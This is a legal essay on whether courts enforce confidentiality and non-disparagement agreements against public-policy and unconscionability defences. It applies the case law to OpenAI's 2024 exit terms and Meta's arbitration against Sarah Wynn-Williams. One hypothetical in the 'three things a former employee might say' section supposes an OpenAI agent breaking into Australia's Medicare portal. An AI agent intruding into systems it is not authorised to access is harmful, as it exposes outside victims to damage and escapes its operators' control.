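If a court refuses to enforce the contract, the firm still doesn't have to pay the $500 million, but the employee's promise is worth less to it. If the firm thinks there is an even chance that she will talk anyway, her promise is worth about $25 million, still much more than she is asking. The firm could also pay her monthly for as long as she keeps quiet, and never need a court. Hoffman and Lampmann accept that people would find such ways around the rule, but think they would make fewer of these contracts because the substitutes are more trouble. They draw a comparison with clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor, which are less common, but still used,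 in states whose courts won't enforce them.

The loss of $452 million makes the contract inefficient, but it doesn't prove that anybody has been wronged. If a television network pays a rival's popular comedian to retire because his show is ruining its ratings, ten million fans may each lose $50 worth of enjoyment. They are worse off but have no complaint of their own, like the town that never gets the baker's rye bread recipe.

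A contract can also wrong someone even when it produces a net gain. Suppose the defect will kill one customer and harm nobody else, and an economist values a life at $10 million. The firm and the employee still gain $48 million between them, so the contract produces a net gain of $38 million, but that doesn't answer the customer's complaint. The externality account therefore gives courts a reason to protect outsiders without requiring them to decide whether the outsiders have been wronged. To show that they have been, we still need to identify a right they hold or use one of the substitutes that Cornell proposes.

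Nearly every contract also burdens somebody, so courts can't refuse to enforce all the contracts that do. Hoffman and Lampmann think lawyers and judges share an unstated sense of where to stop. A court may refuse to enforce a contract if it hides a physical or severe emotional risk from potential victims whom the parties could easily have identified, especially if the person who broke the contract doesn't seem to have acted in bad faith. The patients in the engineer's hospitals fit this description well. People whom some future technology might harm fit it less well because they are harder to identify in advance.

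### Two teachers, a nurse and a basketball player

Few cases test this. Hoffman and Lampmann searched a legal database with no date limit and read 321 results. Most concerned trade secrets and competition. In several of the others, an employer had promised to keep quiet about an employee and then told somebody.

In *Bowman v. Parma Board of Education* (1988), an Ohio school district discovered that a teacher had molested pupils. It let him leave under a settlement with a non-disclosure clause. A member of the school board later heard that he was teaching in another district and phoned to warn that district. The second district employed him anyway, and he abused more children. The teacher's estate sued over the phone call. The appeals court called the clause "void and unenforceable", because enforcing it would expose children to "a completely unacceptable risk of physical, mental and emotional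 harm". The court cited no authority in that passage, apparently because the judges thought the answer was too obvious to need any.

*Picton v. Anderson Union High School District* (1996) also concerned a teacher, whom female students in California had accused of rape. He resigned in return for a financial package and a mutual promise of confidentiality. The district then reported the charges to the state commission that licenses teachers, and he sued. He lost because the law required the district to make that report, and a contract can't cancel a legal duty to inform the authorities. This reason is much narrower than the one in *Bowman*, and the court didn't have to decide how dangerous he was.

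The nurse in *Giannecchini v. Hospital of St. Raphael* (2000) did better. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Connecticut hospital dismissed Michael Giannecchini in March 1993, after at least one warning about medication errors. In a later settlement, it agreed not to tell any new employer about the dismissal. When he applied for another nursing job, the hospital told the new employer about the errors.

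The judge wrote that the contract affected "a third interest unrepresented at the bargaining table", the patient's. Patients are often helpless, and any patient would hope that a hospital knew about a nurse's past mistakes when hiring. The deal suited both the nurse and his old employer, but that did not justify it to the patient.

The judge still enforced the contract, though he reached that conclusion "unhappily". Connecticut's legislature had passed a law giving employees some privacy in their employment records, and both sides agreed that this law set the controlling policy. A court can therefore openly acknowledge that a contract of silence endangers people who never agreed to it, and still enforce it.

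In *Sanchez v. County of San Bernardino* (2009), the danger was smaller and the employee won. A senior county official in California had an affair with the head of the sheriff's deputies' union. She resigned under an agreement that required confidentiality, but the county disclosed the affair. The trial court ruled for the county on public policy grounds, but the appeals court reversed. No statute required the county to disclose the affair, and the judges were reluctant to invent a public policy without firm guidance from the legislature.

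The last case is about private money and a private secret. In *Jordan v. Knafel* (2005), a woman said that the basketball player Michael Jordan had promised her $5 million to keep quiet about his alleged paternity of her child. The trial judge refused to enforce any agreement for "hush money". An Illinois appeals court reversed, because it saw nothing wrong in principle with paying for silence about a private matter. It added that a contract for silence might be unenforceable if it suppressed information about public safety. (She never collected. Jordan turned out not to be the father, and the courts later rejected her claim for that reason.)

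These decisions are only indirect evidence about contracts that silence employees. In the first four, an institution had promised to protect the reputation of an individual, whose privacy counted in favour of secrecy. A company that silences an employee about its own conduct has no private life to protect. On the other hand, an employee who talks to a reporter is not passing information to someone who can act on it discreetly, as a school board does when it warns another board.

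### Telling the authorities and telling the newspapers

Whether courts enforce silence depends heavily on who hears the secret, and people who talk to the authorities are usually safe. In *Fomby-Denson v. Department of the Army* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a settlement couldn't stop the Army from reporting misconduct to law enforcement. Another federal court decided in 1996 that a company couldn't use settlements to prevent employees from communicating with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work.

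Courts have also refused to enforce silence when someone told the victims or people who could protect them. In *Bowman*, the teacher's side argued that the board member had told another school board and not the police, but the court still refused to enforce the contract. In *Lachman*, the surveyors told the victims, who were landowners, directly.

Someone who goes to the media has much less protection. Hoffman and Lampmann find that people who breach a contract by leaking to the press and then appeal to free speech rarely if ever win. In one case they discuss, the National Abortion Federation, an association of abortion providers, sued anti-abortion activists who had signed confidentiality agreements to get into its meetings and then secretly filmed them. The activists said the videos showed serious wrongdoing. In 2016 a federal judge rejected their public policy defence at a preliminary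 stage, partly because publication could endanger the providers.

In 1995 this protection did little for Jeffrey Wigand, a former executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The company had sued him for breaching a confidentiality agreement, and he settled the suit by signing a new one. In it he promised not to disclose any information he had acquired in the job, or to say anything that might "otherwise reflect negatively on B&W or its products". He then recorded an interview for the CBS news programme *60 Minutes*. CBS cancelled the broadcast because it feared that Brown & Williamson would sue it for interfering with his contract. It aired the interview only in February 1996, after other news organisations had published his accusations.

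A Kentucky court issued a temporary order forbidding Wigand to speak, and it lasted for months. His lawyers argued that Brown & Williamson was using the agreement to impede criminal investigations, and they had precedents for that argument. They also argued that the agreement hid information about public health, but according to Garfield, they could cite no contract case for this and had to rely on dismissal cases and a whistleblower statute. The company dropped its suit in 1997 as part of a wider settlement between the tobacco industry and state attorneys general, so no court ruled on whether the agreement was enforceable, and the case set no precedent on that question.

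Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore (2019) is an important exception. Ashley Overbey called the police to report a burglary, and they arrested her. She sued, and the city agreed to pay her $63,000 in a settlement that forbade her to talk about her allegations. When she replied to hostile comments about herself on a newspaper's website, the city kept half. A divided federal appeals court refused to enforce her promise of silence, because the public's interest in hearing complaints about the police outweighed the city's interest in avoiding them.

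Overbey was speaking to the whole public and won, but she had made her promise to a government, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts disagree over whether First Amendment values also limit what private companies can do. Garfield thinks those values should carry some weight even between private parties, because a judge who orders someone to pay damages for speaking is using public power.

Courts also go further than usual under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Judges have to approve settlements of claims under the Act, and they routinely reject non-disclosure clauses because Congress wanted workers to know their rights and workers often learn about them from each other. So courts can protect disclosure to ordinary people when a statute's purpose depends on it.

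It makes some sense to treat officials and newspapers differently. A regulator can check a claim before acting on it and keep a trade secret confidential, so telling a regulator harms the company less than telling a newspaper. But reporting to officials protects the public only if some authority has the power to act. The Right to Warn signatories complained that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. For an employee worried about such a risk, even a well-protected right to tell the authorities may help very little.

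### How often does the defence succeed?

The legal scholar David Friedman counted cases and found that public policy defences based on a statute succeeded 45 per cent of the time. This figure is less encouraging for the engineer than it sounds, because it covers contracts of every kind and leaves out defences that rest only on the general public welfare, the kind she would probably need.

Hoffman and Lampmann warn against reading much into such figures, because the cases that reach a published opinion aren't typical. Companies have little reason to sue over a hopeless clause, and employees with a hopeless defence usually settle, so judges mostly decide close cases, and each side wins some of them. If courts became much more sympathetic to people who break their silence, companies would drop their weakest suits, employees with weaker defences would fight on instead of settling, and the success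 rate might hardly change.

The count also leaves out everyone who obeyed their contract. In the 1990s the insurer U.S. Healthcare had a contract clause that forbade its doctors to say anything that could undermine patients' confidence in the company. Suing a doctor for breaking it would have looked terrible, and the company dropped the clause soon after the public learned of it. The clause may have kept many doctors quiet without ever leading to a court judgment.

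Many disputes never reach a judge because the contract sends them to a private arbitrator, as OpenAI's exit papers did. Hila Keren, reviewing *Hushing Contracts* for Jotwell in 2019, considers this one of the most serious problems for anyone who wants courts to police such contracts. She suggests that judges start by refusing to enforce some of the arbitration clauses.

### The "unruly horse"

Judges have long distrusted this defence. In 1824 an English judge, Sir James Burrough, called public policy "a very unruly horse" and warned that a rider could never know where it would take him. Lawyers have repeated the line ever since. The worry is that judges will mistake their own preferences for the public good, when voters have elected a legislature to make such decisions. A judge sees one dispute between two parties, whereas legislators can hold hearings and gather evidence, for example on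 whether a ban on secret settlements would leave victims with less money.

History gives this worry some support. Courts once refused to enforce contracts made on a Sunday, and they also used the defence to punish what they saw as sexual immorality. Judges can still use the defence, but this history is a good reason for them to be wary of their own certainty, even in a case like *Bowman*, where the result was surely right.

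Garfield's method answers part of the objection, because it has judges look for balances that lawmakers have already struck. But a law against taking money to conceal a crime doesn't address a contract to hide a defect from customers, so somebody has to decide how far to extend it. *Giannecchini* also shows that deferring to legislators can leave the public worse off. The legislature had passed a general law about employment records, and it isn't obvious that any of its members was thinking about a nurse who makes dangerous mistakes.

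Hoffman and Lampmann argue that the defence is less dangerous than it looks, because judges develop it slowly and can change course. If refusing to enforce these contracts discouraged victims from coming forward, the next court could decide differently, probably sooner than a deadlocked legislature could repeal a statute. But because the next court may change the rule, an employee deciding whether to risk her savings by speaking cannot be sure beforehand whether her contract will be enforced.

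In *The Public Limits of Private Justice*, Bowley (2025), who teaches law in Canada, argues that when a court accepts the public policy defence, the contract only ever becomes unenforceable. Judges and scholars call these contracts "void", "unenforceable", "invalid" and several other things, Bowley notes, usually without explaining how public policy could have such effects. A void contract never had legal force, whereas an unenforceable one still exists, but the court won't use the state's power to make anyone keep it or pay for breaking it.

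This makes the judge's role look more modest. The company is asking a public institution to punish someone for giving a warning, and a court that refuses hasn't written a new law for everyone else. But the judge still has to decide when to refuse. Bowley would have courts do so when enforcing a private bargain would change the civic entitlements on which a liberal democracy depends, though he admits this test may be hard to apply. It fits a promise not to testify, which interferes with the courts. It fits the engineer's promise less well, because her patients are worried about being poisoned, not about their standing as citizens. A court that followed Bowley would probably refuse to enforce fewer contracts of silence than one that followed Hoffman and Lampmann.

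If courts only decline to help, it also matters who has the money. The engineer already has her $2 million, so the company needs a judge to get anything from her, and she is free to speak if the judge refuses. A company that still controls what it promised can keep it, and then the employee needs a judge. Garfield notes that a court can do more than decline to help. It can strike out the promise of silence and enforce the rest of the contract, and Overbey needed something like this to claim the half of her settlement that Baltimore had kept.

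## Would OpenAI's exit terms have been void as against public policy?

No court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms, so any answer is an estimate. The company dropped its non-disparagement clause within a week of Vox's first report, and no lawsuit to enforce such a clause has come to light. Most likely, OpenAI could have protected its trade secrets but would have struggled to take anyone's equity under California law. It might well have won against a former employee who criticised it in general terms in a newspaper.

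### Which law, and who decides?

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California law would probably have governed the release for most people who signed it. Under California's Civil Code, a contract is unlawful if it is contrary to an express provision of law, to the policy of express law, or to good morals. This wording gives judges reason to look for a statute, and in May 2024 an employee worried about a future AI model had little to cite. California didn't pass a law protecting AI employees who report catastrophic risks until 2025.

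The power to cancel equity came from a different contract, the Aestas agreement. OpenAI generally set up its companies in Delaware, so Delaware law probably governs that agreement. Delaware's legislature has declared a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in agreements of this kind. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), partners in a financial firm had agreed to lose deferred payments if they left and competed with it. A lower court thought the term unreasonable, but the Delaware Supreme Court enforced it, reasoning that the partners were still free to compete and had only agreed to lose the payments if they did. OpenAI could argue that a former employee was likewise free to criticise it and had only agreed to risk losing equity by doing so.

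A California court wouldn't have to accept this. Under *Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court* (1992), it applies the law the parties chose unless that law conflicts with a fundamental policy of California and California has a materially greater interest in the dispute. Someone who lived, worked and earned her units in San Francisco would have a good argument that California's interest is materially greater.

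But a judge probably wouldn't have heard the case, because the release sent disputes to a private arbitrator. The US Supreme Court held in *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006) that the arbitrator decides whether a contract is valid, unless the challenge is to the arbitration clause itself. So an employee couldn't avoid arbitration just by arguing that the whole release was void.

An arbitrator can accept a public policy defence, but an employee who loses has little recourse. The California Supreme Court held in *Moncharsh v. Heily & Blase* (1992) that courts generally can't overturn an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. It left some room for awards that violate a policy the legislature has made explicit. That exception helped the employee in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), where an arbitrator had enforced an investment firm's confidentiality terms. The terms were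 so broad that they would have kept him out of his profession, which a California statute forbids, and an appeals court threw out the award. In 2024 someone who wanted to warn the public about AI had no comparable statute, so she would probably have had one chance to win, and in private. (That privacy isn't guaranteed. AZA, a law firm that represented a dismissed Meta engineer, reports that a California judge found the company's secretive employee arbitrations unfairly one-sided and allowed their results to become public.)

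### Trade secrets

The non-disclosure clause is the easiest part of the release to defend. A company that couldn't protect its model designs would be reluctant to show them to its own safety researchers, which would leave everyone worse off.

An employee could object that the clause also covers staffing, practices and "philosophies". It would stop her from saying that OpenAI had halved its safety team, even though this would do little to help a competitor build anything. *Brown* gives her some support, although the court was protecting a man's right to work rather than anyone's right to hear from him.

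An arbitrator would very likely have enforced the clause for designs and code, and probably for ordinary business plans. OpenAI's position would have been much weaker if its only reason for hiding a fact was that it would alarm people. Even if the employee had won on that point, the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining would still have bound her unless she defeated that as well.

### The lifetime ban on criticism

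People can usually sign away their freedom to criticise. In *ITT Telecom Products v. Dooley* (1989), a California appeals court said that a person can waive even First Amendment rights by contract, and non-disparagement clauses are common in ordinary settlements. OpenAI could add that its clause covered only statements calculated to harm its reputation, and that anyone who knew of a real danger could still report it to a government agency. It could also cite *Sanchez*, since the legislature had given judges no clear guidance on warnings about AI.

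On the other side, the ban covered true statements, never ended and made no exception for safety. OpenAI had written that this technology might lead to human extinction, so it could hardly tell an arbitrator that the public had no serious interest in hearing how carefully it was working. OpenAI's interest in the ban was mostly in avoiding embarrassment, since other clauses already protected its secrets. And because OpenAI paid nothing new for the promise, it would have lost nothing it had paid for if an arbitrator had refused to enforce it.

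California's laws against silencing people about illegal conduct at work could help either side. The employee could argue that these laws show a general policy in favour of speaking up, and OpenAI could reply that legislators chose to protect only talk about illegal conduct.

Since the company wins a close case, OpenAI would probably have won against an employee who made general complaints about its culture or haste. An employee who truthfully warned of a specific and serious danger would perhaps have had a slightly better than even chance of winning.

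### The ban on revealing the agreement

Parties to a settlement often keep its terms secret, and they can have decent reasons. A company may not want departing employees to use earlier payouts to negotiate their own, and an employee may not want her relatives to know how much she received.

These reasons hardly apply to OpenAI's release, a standard form with no negotiated payout in it. The main term left to hide was the promise not to criticise, and keeping that promise secret makes a former employee's silence misleading. Secrecy also keeps her from comparing terms with colleagues about to receive the same papers. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board had ruled that a hospital broke federal labour law by offering laid-off workers severance agreements that banned both criticism and disclosure of the terms.

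An arbitrator might have let OpenAI keep the number of someone's units confidential. It seems much less likely that one would have made a former employee pay damages for telling a reporter why she couldn't comment. OpenAI would have had to show how much it lost because of that remark, and any loss would have come from people learning the truth about its contract.

### Loss of equity as the penalty

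Vox consulted employment and labour lawyers and quoted one by name, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". That is strong criticism by the standards of normal employer practice, but it doesn't settle whether a court would enforce the terms. A Delaware judge could agree with her and still hold an employee to the agreement they had signed.

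California law is stricter, and bars employers from making workers release a claim to wages they have already earned in order to receive them. It is unclear whether OpenAI's units count as wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court treated restricted shares as a form of pay, but held that a man who resigned before his shares vested hadn't yet earned them. This suggests that an employee who stays until the shares vest has earned them. OpenAI could answer that its units were interests in a company, and that employees knew the conditions when they accepted them.

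California courts also refuse to enforce a penalty that bears no reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have expected. Suppose two former employees give the same interview, and one has ten times as many units as the other. The interviews do OpenAI the same damage, but the employee with more units stands to lose ten times as much, because the loss depends on how much the company had paid them rather than on what they said.

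If OpenAI had cancelled someone's units because they never signed the release, it could have argued that signing was a condition of keeping the units and that nobody was losing them for breaching a contract. It would have had more trouble using paragraph 11 of the release to take units back from someone who signed and later spoke. The loss of equity was probably the weakest of the four terms under California law, but OpenAI may have had the better case under Delaware law.

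### Would the whole release have fallen?

Under California's Civil Code, a contract with both lawful and unlawful objects is void only as to the unlawful ones. In *Ramirez v. Charter Communications* (2024), the state's Supreme Court explained that judges deciding whether to remove unfair terms and enforce the rest of a contract should ask whether the illegality is central to the contract, whether they can remove it without rewriting the contract, and whether removing it would serve the interests of justice.

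Most of OpenAI's 25 paragraphs were an ordinary waiver of lawsuits, so an arbitrator would probably have cut out the offending parts and kept the rest. The best argument against this is that if a company risks losing only the clause it should never have written, it has little reason not to write it and hope that most people obey. *Ramirez* allows judges to take that incentive into account.

The employee might not have wanted the whole release declared void. Under the Aestas agreement, she kept her units only if she delivered a valid release of claims. If an arbitrator voided the entire document, OpenAI could say she had never delivered one and try to cancel her units. She would do better if the arbitrator struck out only the promise of silence, because she would keep her equity, though she would lose her right to sue. The public should be indifferent between these outcomes, since she is free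 to speak in both.

### Three things a former employee might say

Suppose a researcher signs the release in early 2024, leaves, and finds that she has something to say.

**She tells a regulator that OpenAI has covered up a security breach.** If the regulator is an American state or federal agency, the release itself allows this. Even if it didn't, she would very likely win. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), a California court refused to enforce a settlement that stopped a stockbroker's clients from discussing the broker's misconduct with regulators. The release's written exception doesn't cover foreign governments. If she had told Services Australia that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, she would have had to rely on the public policy defence. She should still have won, because she would have been telling the victim, as the surveyors did in *Lachman*.

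**She tells a newspaper that the company neglects safety.** If she reveals nothing confidential, only the ban on criticism applies, but she might well lose if she makes only vague remarks about a reckless culture. She could strengthen her defence by describing a particular test that managers skipped and the people this put at risk. But the skipped test is probably confidential, so describing it would also break the non-disclosure clause. She would then have to defeat both clauses to defend the warning that was more useful to the public.

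A former employee who published a model's technical details would almost certainly lose, even if she sincerely believed they proved the model was dangerous, because she could have given the warning without publishing them. Voiding the contract wouldn't save her either, because trade secret law would still apply.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

An arbitrator has dealt with a similar clause at another technology company. Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company, now called Meta, fired her in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement, quoted in her *Complaint* (2026), in which she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company or its staff. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in which she accuses her former boss of sexual harassment and describes the company's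 efforts to please Chinese officials. A Meta spokesperson told KQED that the book mixed old news with false accusations, and that the company had fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior".

Meta went to arbitration four days before publication. An emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing that she didn't attend, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). She says Meta sent the notice to an email address she had stopped using years before. On 12 March Gowen found that Meta was likely to win its claim and would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". He ordered her to stop promoting the book and criticising Meta. The order didn't bind her publisher, which hadn't signed the agreement, and the book became a number one bestseller.

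Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says that Gowen refused to lift the order later that month. By her account, he suggested that she couldn't even talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified before a Senate subcommittee nine days later anyway. OpenAI's written exceptions also leave out legislators, so its terms could have been read to bar a former employee from calling a senator's office about a dangerous model.

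In May 2026 Wynn-Williams sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, and Meta asked the arbitrator now handling the case to penalise her for that appearance as well. Mediaite's *‘Hostage Situation’* quotes Meta's defence: "This is an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone." An arbitrator did issue the order, but at Meta's request. Meta is also seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach of the severance agreement, according to Fortune (2026).

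She sued in federal court in June 2026, arguing among other things that the clause violates public policy. She relies on two statutes, and both would apply differently to OpenAI:

- **Federal labour law.** She says the clause is an unfair labour practice. The law doesn't protect supervisors, so she has to argue that a director had no real power over hiring and firing. Most OpenAI researchers would find this easier to show.
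- **California's Silenced No More Act.** This makes it unlawful for a separation agreement to stop people from disclosing illegal acts at work. It took effect in 2022, more than four years after she signed, and courts don't usually apply new laws to old contracts. OpenAI's 2024 papers came after the Act, but a test can be reckless without being illegal.

Neither argument depends on how much the public needed to hear from her. Even if she won completely, we would therefore learn little about whether a former AI researcher could win when their only defence is that people are in danger.

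On 4 September 2026 a judge ruled that the former Facebook executive had waived her challenge to the order by taking part in the arbitration for over a year before suing, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*. A former OpenAI employee who wanted a judge to decide would have needed to object much sooner. The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October, but no final decision seems to have become public. In early December, Wilkins (2026) described her as still under the order in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*.

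Her subject was mostly what executives had already done, whereas an AI researcher may want to warn people about something that hasn't happened yet. Such a warning is harder to prove and fewer statutes support it, though far more people may have a stake in hearing it.

Wynn-Williams's bargain was also different, because Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, while OpenAI's standard release offered no new money. Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress, because she needed the health insurance and Meta wouldn't otherwise consider repaying more than $300,000 she had spent on its business. If that is right, part of what Meta offered her was money it already owed, much as OpenAI did. But Meta can still argue that it gave her new money in return for signing, which OpenAI could not argue about its standard release.

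Meta also promised not to disparage her in its own statements. The former OpenAI staff whom the company didn't release in 2024 had similar mutual clauses. Their contracts probably look more like hers than like the standard form OpenAI abandoned, and would be harder to escape, especially if OpenAI paid new money for them.

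## Can unconscionability protect anyone besides the employee?

A former OpenAI employee could also have fought the exit terms without mentioning the public, by arguing that the company had treated her too unfairly for a court to enforce her promise. Lawyers call this defence unconscionability. It suits someone whose employer has threatened her savings, but it is an odd way to protect anyone else, because outsiders could hear her warning only if the company had been unfair to her.

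### Unfair process and unfair terms

California's Civil Code lets a court refuse to enforce a contract, or part of one, that was unconscionable when the parties made it. Justice Stanley Mosk explained how courts should decide this in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000). As a condition of their jobs, Marybeth Armendariz and a colleague had agreed to take any complaint about losing those jobs to a private arbitrator, who could award them only the wages they had lost by the time of the decision. The company could still take its own claims against them to court.

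Mosk wrote that an employee must show both an unfair process, in which unequal bargaining power leads to oppression or surprise, and terms that are too harsh or one-sided. The harsher the terms, the less evidence of an unfair process she needs, and vice versa. Lawyers call this a sliding scale, but her claim fails if either element is missing entirely. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce any part of Armendariz's agreement.

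In *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho* (2019), Justice Carol Corrigan applied the same test to a car dealership's arbitration agreement. A porter had brought the papers to an employee named Kho in his workspace and waited for him to sign. Kho had to sign to keep a job he had held for three years, and the dealership paid him piece rates, so taking time to read the papers would have cost him money. The arbitration clause was a single paragraph of 51 lines in tiny print.

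Corrigan lists five things that help to show oppression: the time the person had to consider the contract, the pressure the other side applied, the contract's length and complexity, the person's education and experience, and whether a lawyer helped. The dealership had behaved so badly that even slightly unfair terms were enough for Kho to win. The court found such terms in a procedure that replaced a quick, free hearing before a state official with something close to a full civil trial. But Corrigan noted that the defence doesn't cover "a simple old-fashioned bad bargain".

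### OpenAI's papers under the test

OpenAI's seven-day deadline wasn't unlawful in itself. California's Silenced No More Act requires employers to give employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, which seven days just about allows. But a week is very little time to make a decision affecting most of a family's wealth, especially when the employee also had to understand the Aestas agreement to know what would happen if she refused to sign.

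Her education would count against her. Mosk wrote that employers put severe economic pressure on "all but the most sought-after employees", and AI researchers are among the most sought-after. But he was discussing people who need a job. A researcher with five job offers can replace her salary, but only OpenAI can let her keep her OpenAI units. Mosk also relied on an earlier case in which a court protected even a chief financial officer because he had no chance to negotiate.

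The ban on criticism also involved surprise. The secrecy clause kept former colleagues from telling an employee about it, so she could easily spend years earning units before discovering the ban that put them at risk.

The terms barred the employee from ever criticising OpenAI, and the standard release contained no matching promise by the company. Mosk accepted that a stronger party may give itself some extra protection if it can point to "business realities" that justify it. OpenAI could easily justify protecting its model designs, but it is hard to see what commercial need required a lifetime ban on true criticism that revealed nothing confidential.

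Unconscionability was probably the best defence under California law for someone who had signed the standard form. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI to say that it had never cancelled anyone's units and never would, because a court judges the contract as the parties made it. Mosk treated an employer's later willingness to soften the terms as, at most, an offer to change them that nobody had accepted.

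The defence would have been less useful to someone who refused to sign the release. If OpenAI cancelled her units, she would have had to challenge section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement instead, and that section looked fairly ordinary when she accepted the agreement.

### A promise bought with the signer's own property

Suppose your landlord owes you a £1,000 deposit and says he will return it only if you promise never to criticise him. You promise, and he pays. He has given you nothing for your promise, because he already owed you the money. Courts have long held that doing what you already owe someone doesn't count as consideration.

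Garfield describes a similar problem with promises of silence that companies obtain after hiring someone. A promise in the original job contract is part of the exchange of work for pay and needs no separate payment. But if the company asks for the promise later, a court may require the company to give something new in return, such as a raise.

OpenAI looks a lot like the landlord, since it offered only that the employee "will retain" units that had already vested. It could answer that the Aestas agreement had always made keeping them conditional on a release. This is a better answer for the waiver of lawsuits, which that agreement mentioned, than for the ban on criticism, which it didn't. OpenAI gave the employee nothing for the ban unless its power to approve the release's wording included the power to add one.

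However, this problem is cheap to fix, because courts generally don't ask whether a payment was big enough. OpenAI could probably have solved it by adding a thousand dollars of new money. Garfield also points out that courts can enforce a promise without consideration if the other side reasonably relied on it and there is no other way to avoid injustice. That wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, because it is hard to think of anything the company did in reliance on people's silence other than let them keep property they already owned.

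The employee could also claim duress. A person may cancel a contract if the other side made an improper threat that left her no reasonable alternative to signing. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a California developer owed an excavation firm about $72,000 and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $50,000 in full settlement. The firm protested that it faced bankruptcy, signed, and later sued. The court let the firm recover the difference because the developer had used the firm's desperation to avoid paying a debt it knew it owed.

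OpenAI would have said that, unlike the developer, it honestly believed it had the right to cancel the units. It could also have argued that employees had an alternative, since Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and kept his equity. But he couldn't have known he would keep the equity when he refused, and few people would call risking most of their family's wealth a reasonable alternative.

Severance doesn't usually raise either problem. Unless the company has already promised it, severance is new money, so an employee who refuses it loses nothing she already owned, however badly she needs it.

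### Can a company take back vested shares?

All this assumes that vested equity belongs to the employee, but Delaware's courts have been rather willing to let companies take back pay that looked earned. They enforced the forfeiture against the departing partners in *Cantor Fitzgerald*, though it was unclear whether that decision covered ordinary employees. In *LKQ v. Rutledge* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court said that the reasoning in *Cantor Fitzgerald* wasn't confined to partnerships. Robert Rutledge was a plant manager at a car parts company, which had given him stock over several years. He had agreed to give up the stock, and to repay what he had made from selling any of it, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He did, and the company sued.

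OpenAI could argue that a leading AI researcher has at least as much choice as a plant manager. But the Delaware court left exceptions for unconscionability and bad faith in *Cantor Fitzgerald*, and it suggested in *LKQ* that judges might still review a forfeiture so long and ruinous that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice. A lifetime ban is certainly long, but OpenAI's researchers would struggle to argue that they were unsophisticated.

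A better argument for them is that Rutledge and the Cantor partners could read in advance exactly what would cost them their money, while OpenAI's employees couldn't, because section 7.5(c) didn't mention criticism. Delaware lets companies like Aestas write almost any terms they want, but they can't opt out of the implied duty of good faith. A judge could decide that the power to approve the wording of a release didn't include the power to add a promise that nobody had agreed to give.

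California law favors employees more, since vested shares may well count as earned wages there. The stockbroker in *Schachter* lost his discounted shares only because he resigned within two years of taking them.

OpenAI could reply that signing the release was one more condition, like staying for two years. The *Schachter* court did let the parties decide what an employee must do to earn her shares. But staying at work is part of what the company pays her for, while promising silence after the work is finished looks much more like something the company demands before it will release her pay.

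### Two engineers with the same warning

Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Carl, leave the company whose program misses lethal drug combinations, and both know about the flaw. The company tells Ruth to promise silence within a week or lose vested shares worth $2 million. It offers Carl $5 million in new money for the same promise, gives him three months to decide, pays for a lawyer of his choice, and promises never to criticise him either. Carl signs happily.

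The patients lose the same warning whether Ruth or Carl is silenced, but Ruth has a strong complaint and Carl has almost none. The company rushed Ruth, threatened her property and gave her nothing she didn't already have. Carl might tell a judge that $5 million was too tempting, but courts don't treat generosity as oppression.

The patients are probably worse off with Carl. Suppose that anyone who breaks the promise must pay the full sum, $2 million for Ruth or $5 million for Carl, unless a court refuses to enforce it. If Ruth's lawyer gives her an 80 per cent chance of winning, phoning the hospitals will cost her $400,000 on average. If Carl has a 10 per cent chance, the same call will cost him $4.5 million. A company that wants to avoid a charge of unconscionability would move from Ruth's contract towards Carl's, and each improvement in how it treated its engineers would make the patients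 less likely to hear from them.

Garfield noticed this problem in the 1990s. A U.S. Healthcare doctor with an otherwise good contract might have no reason to challenge the company's ban on criticism, since the ban harmed her patients rather than her. Garfield concludes that unconscionability is "not well suited" to policing silence that threatens the public.

Carl could have a complaint if the company had deceived him, perhaps by telling him that the flaw was trivial when its managers knew it had already killed someone. He could then say that he hadn't understood what he was selling, and a court might well let him out of the deal. But part of his grievance would be that he had sold his silence for too little, which is not what the dead patient's family would complain about.

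### Can harm to outsiders make a term unconscionable?

If Carl changed his mind, his lawyer could try another argument. Corrigan wrote that unconscionable terms include those that "contravene the public interest or public policy". A promise to hide a lethal flaw surely does that, so perhaps the harm to patients could make the terms unfair, even though Carl did very well out of the deal. But he would still have to show that the process was unfair, and it wasn't, because he had three months with a lawyer.

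It also seems wrong to describe the problem as unfairness to Carl. Mosk treated unfairness to employees and violation of public policy as separate objections. He called the one-sided duty to arbitrate in Armendariz's agreement unconscionable because it was unfair to the employees. He held that the agreement's limit on damages violated public policy, because the law against discrimination protects the public as well as the employee, and a private agreement can't set aside a law made for a public reason.

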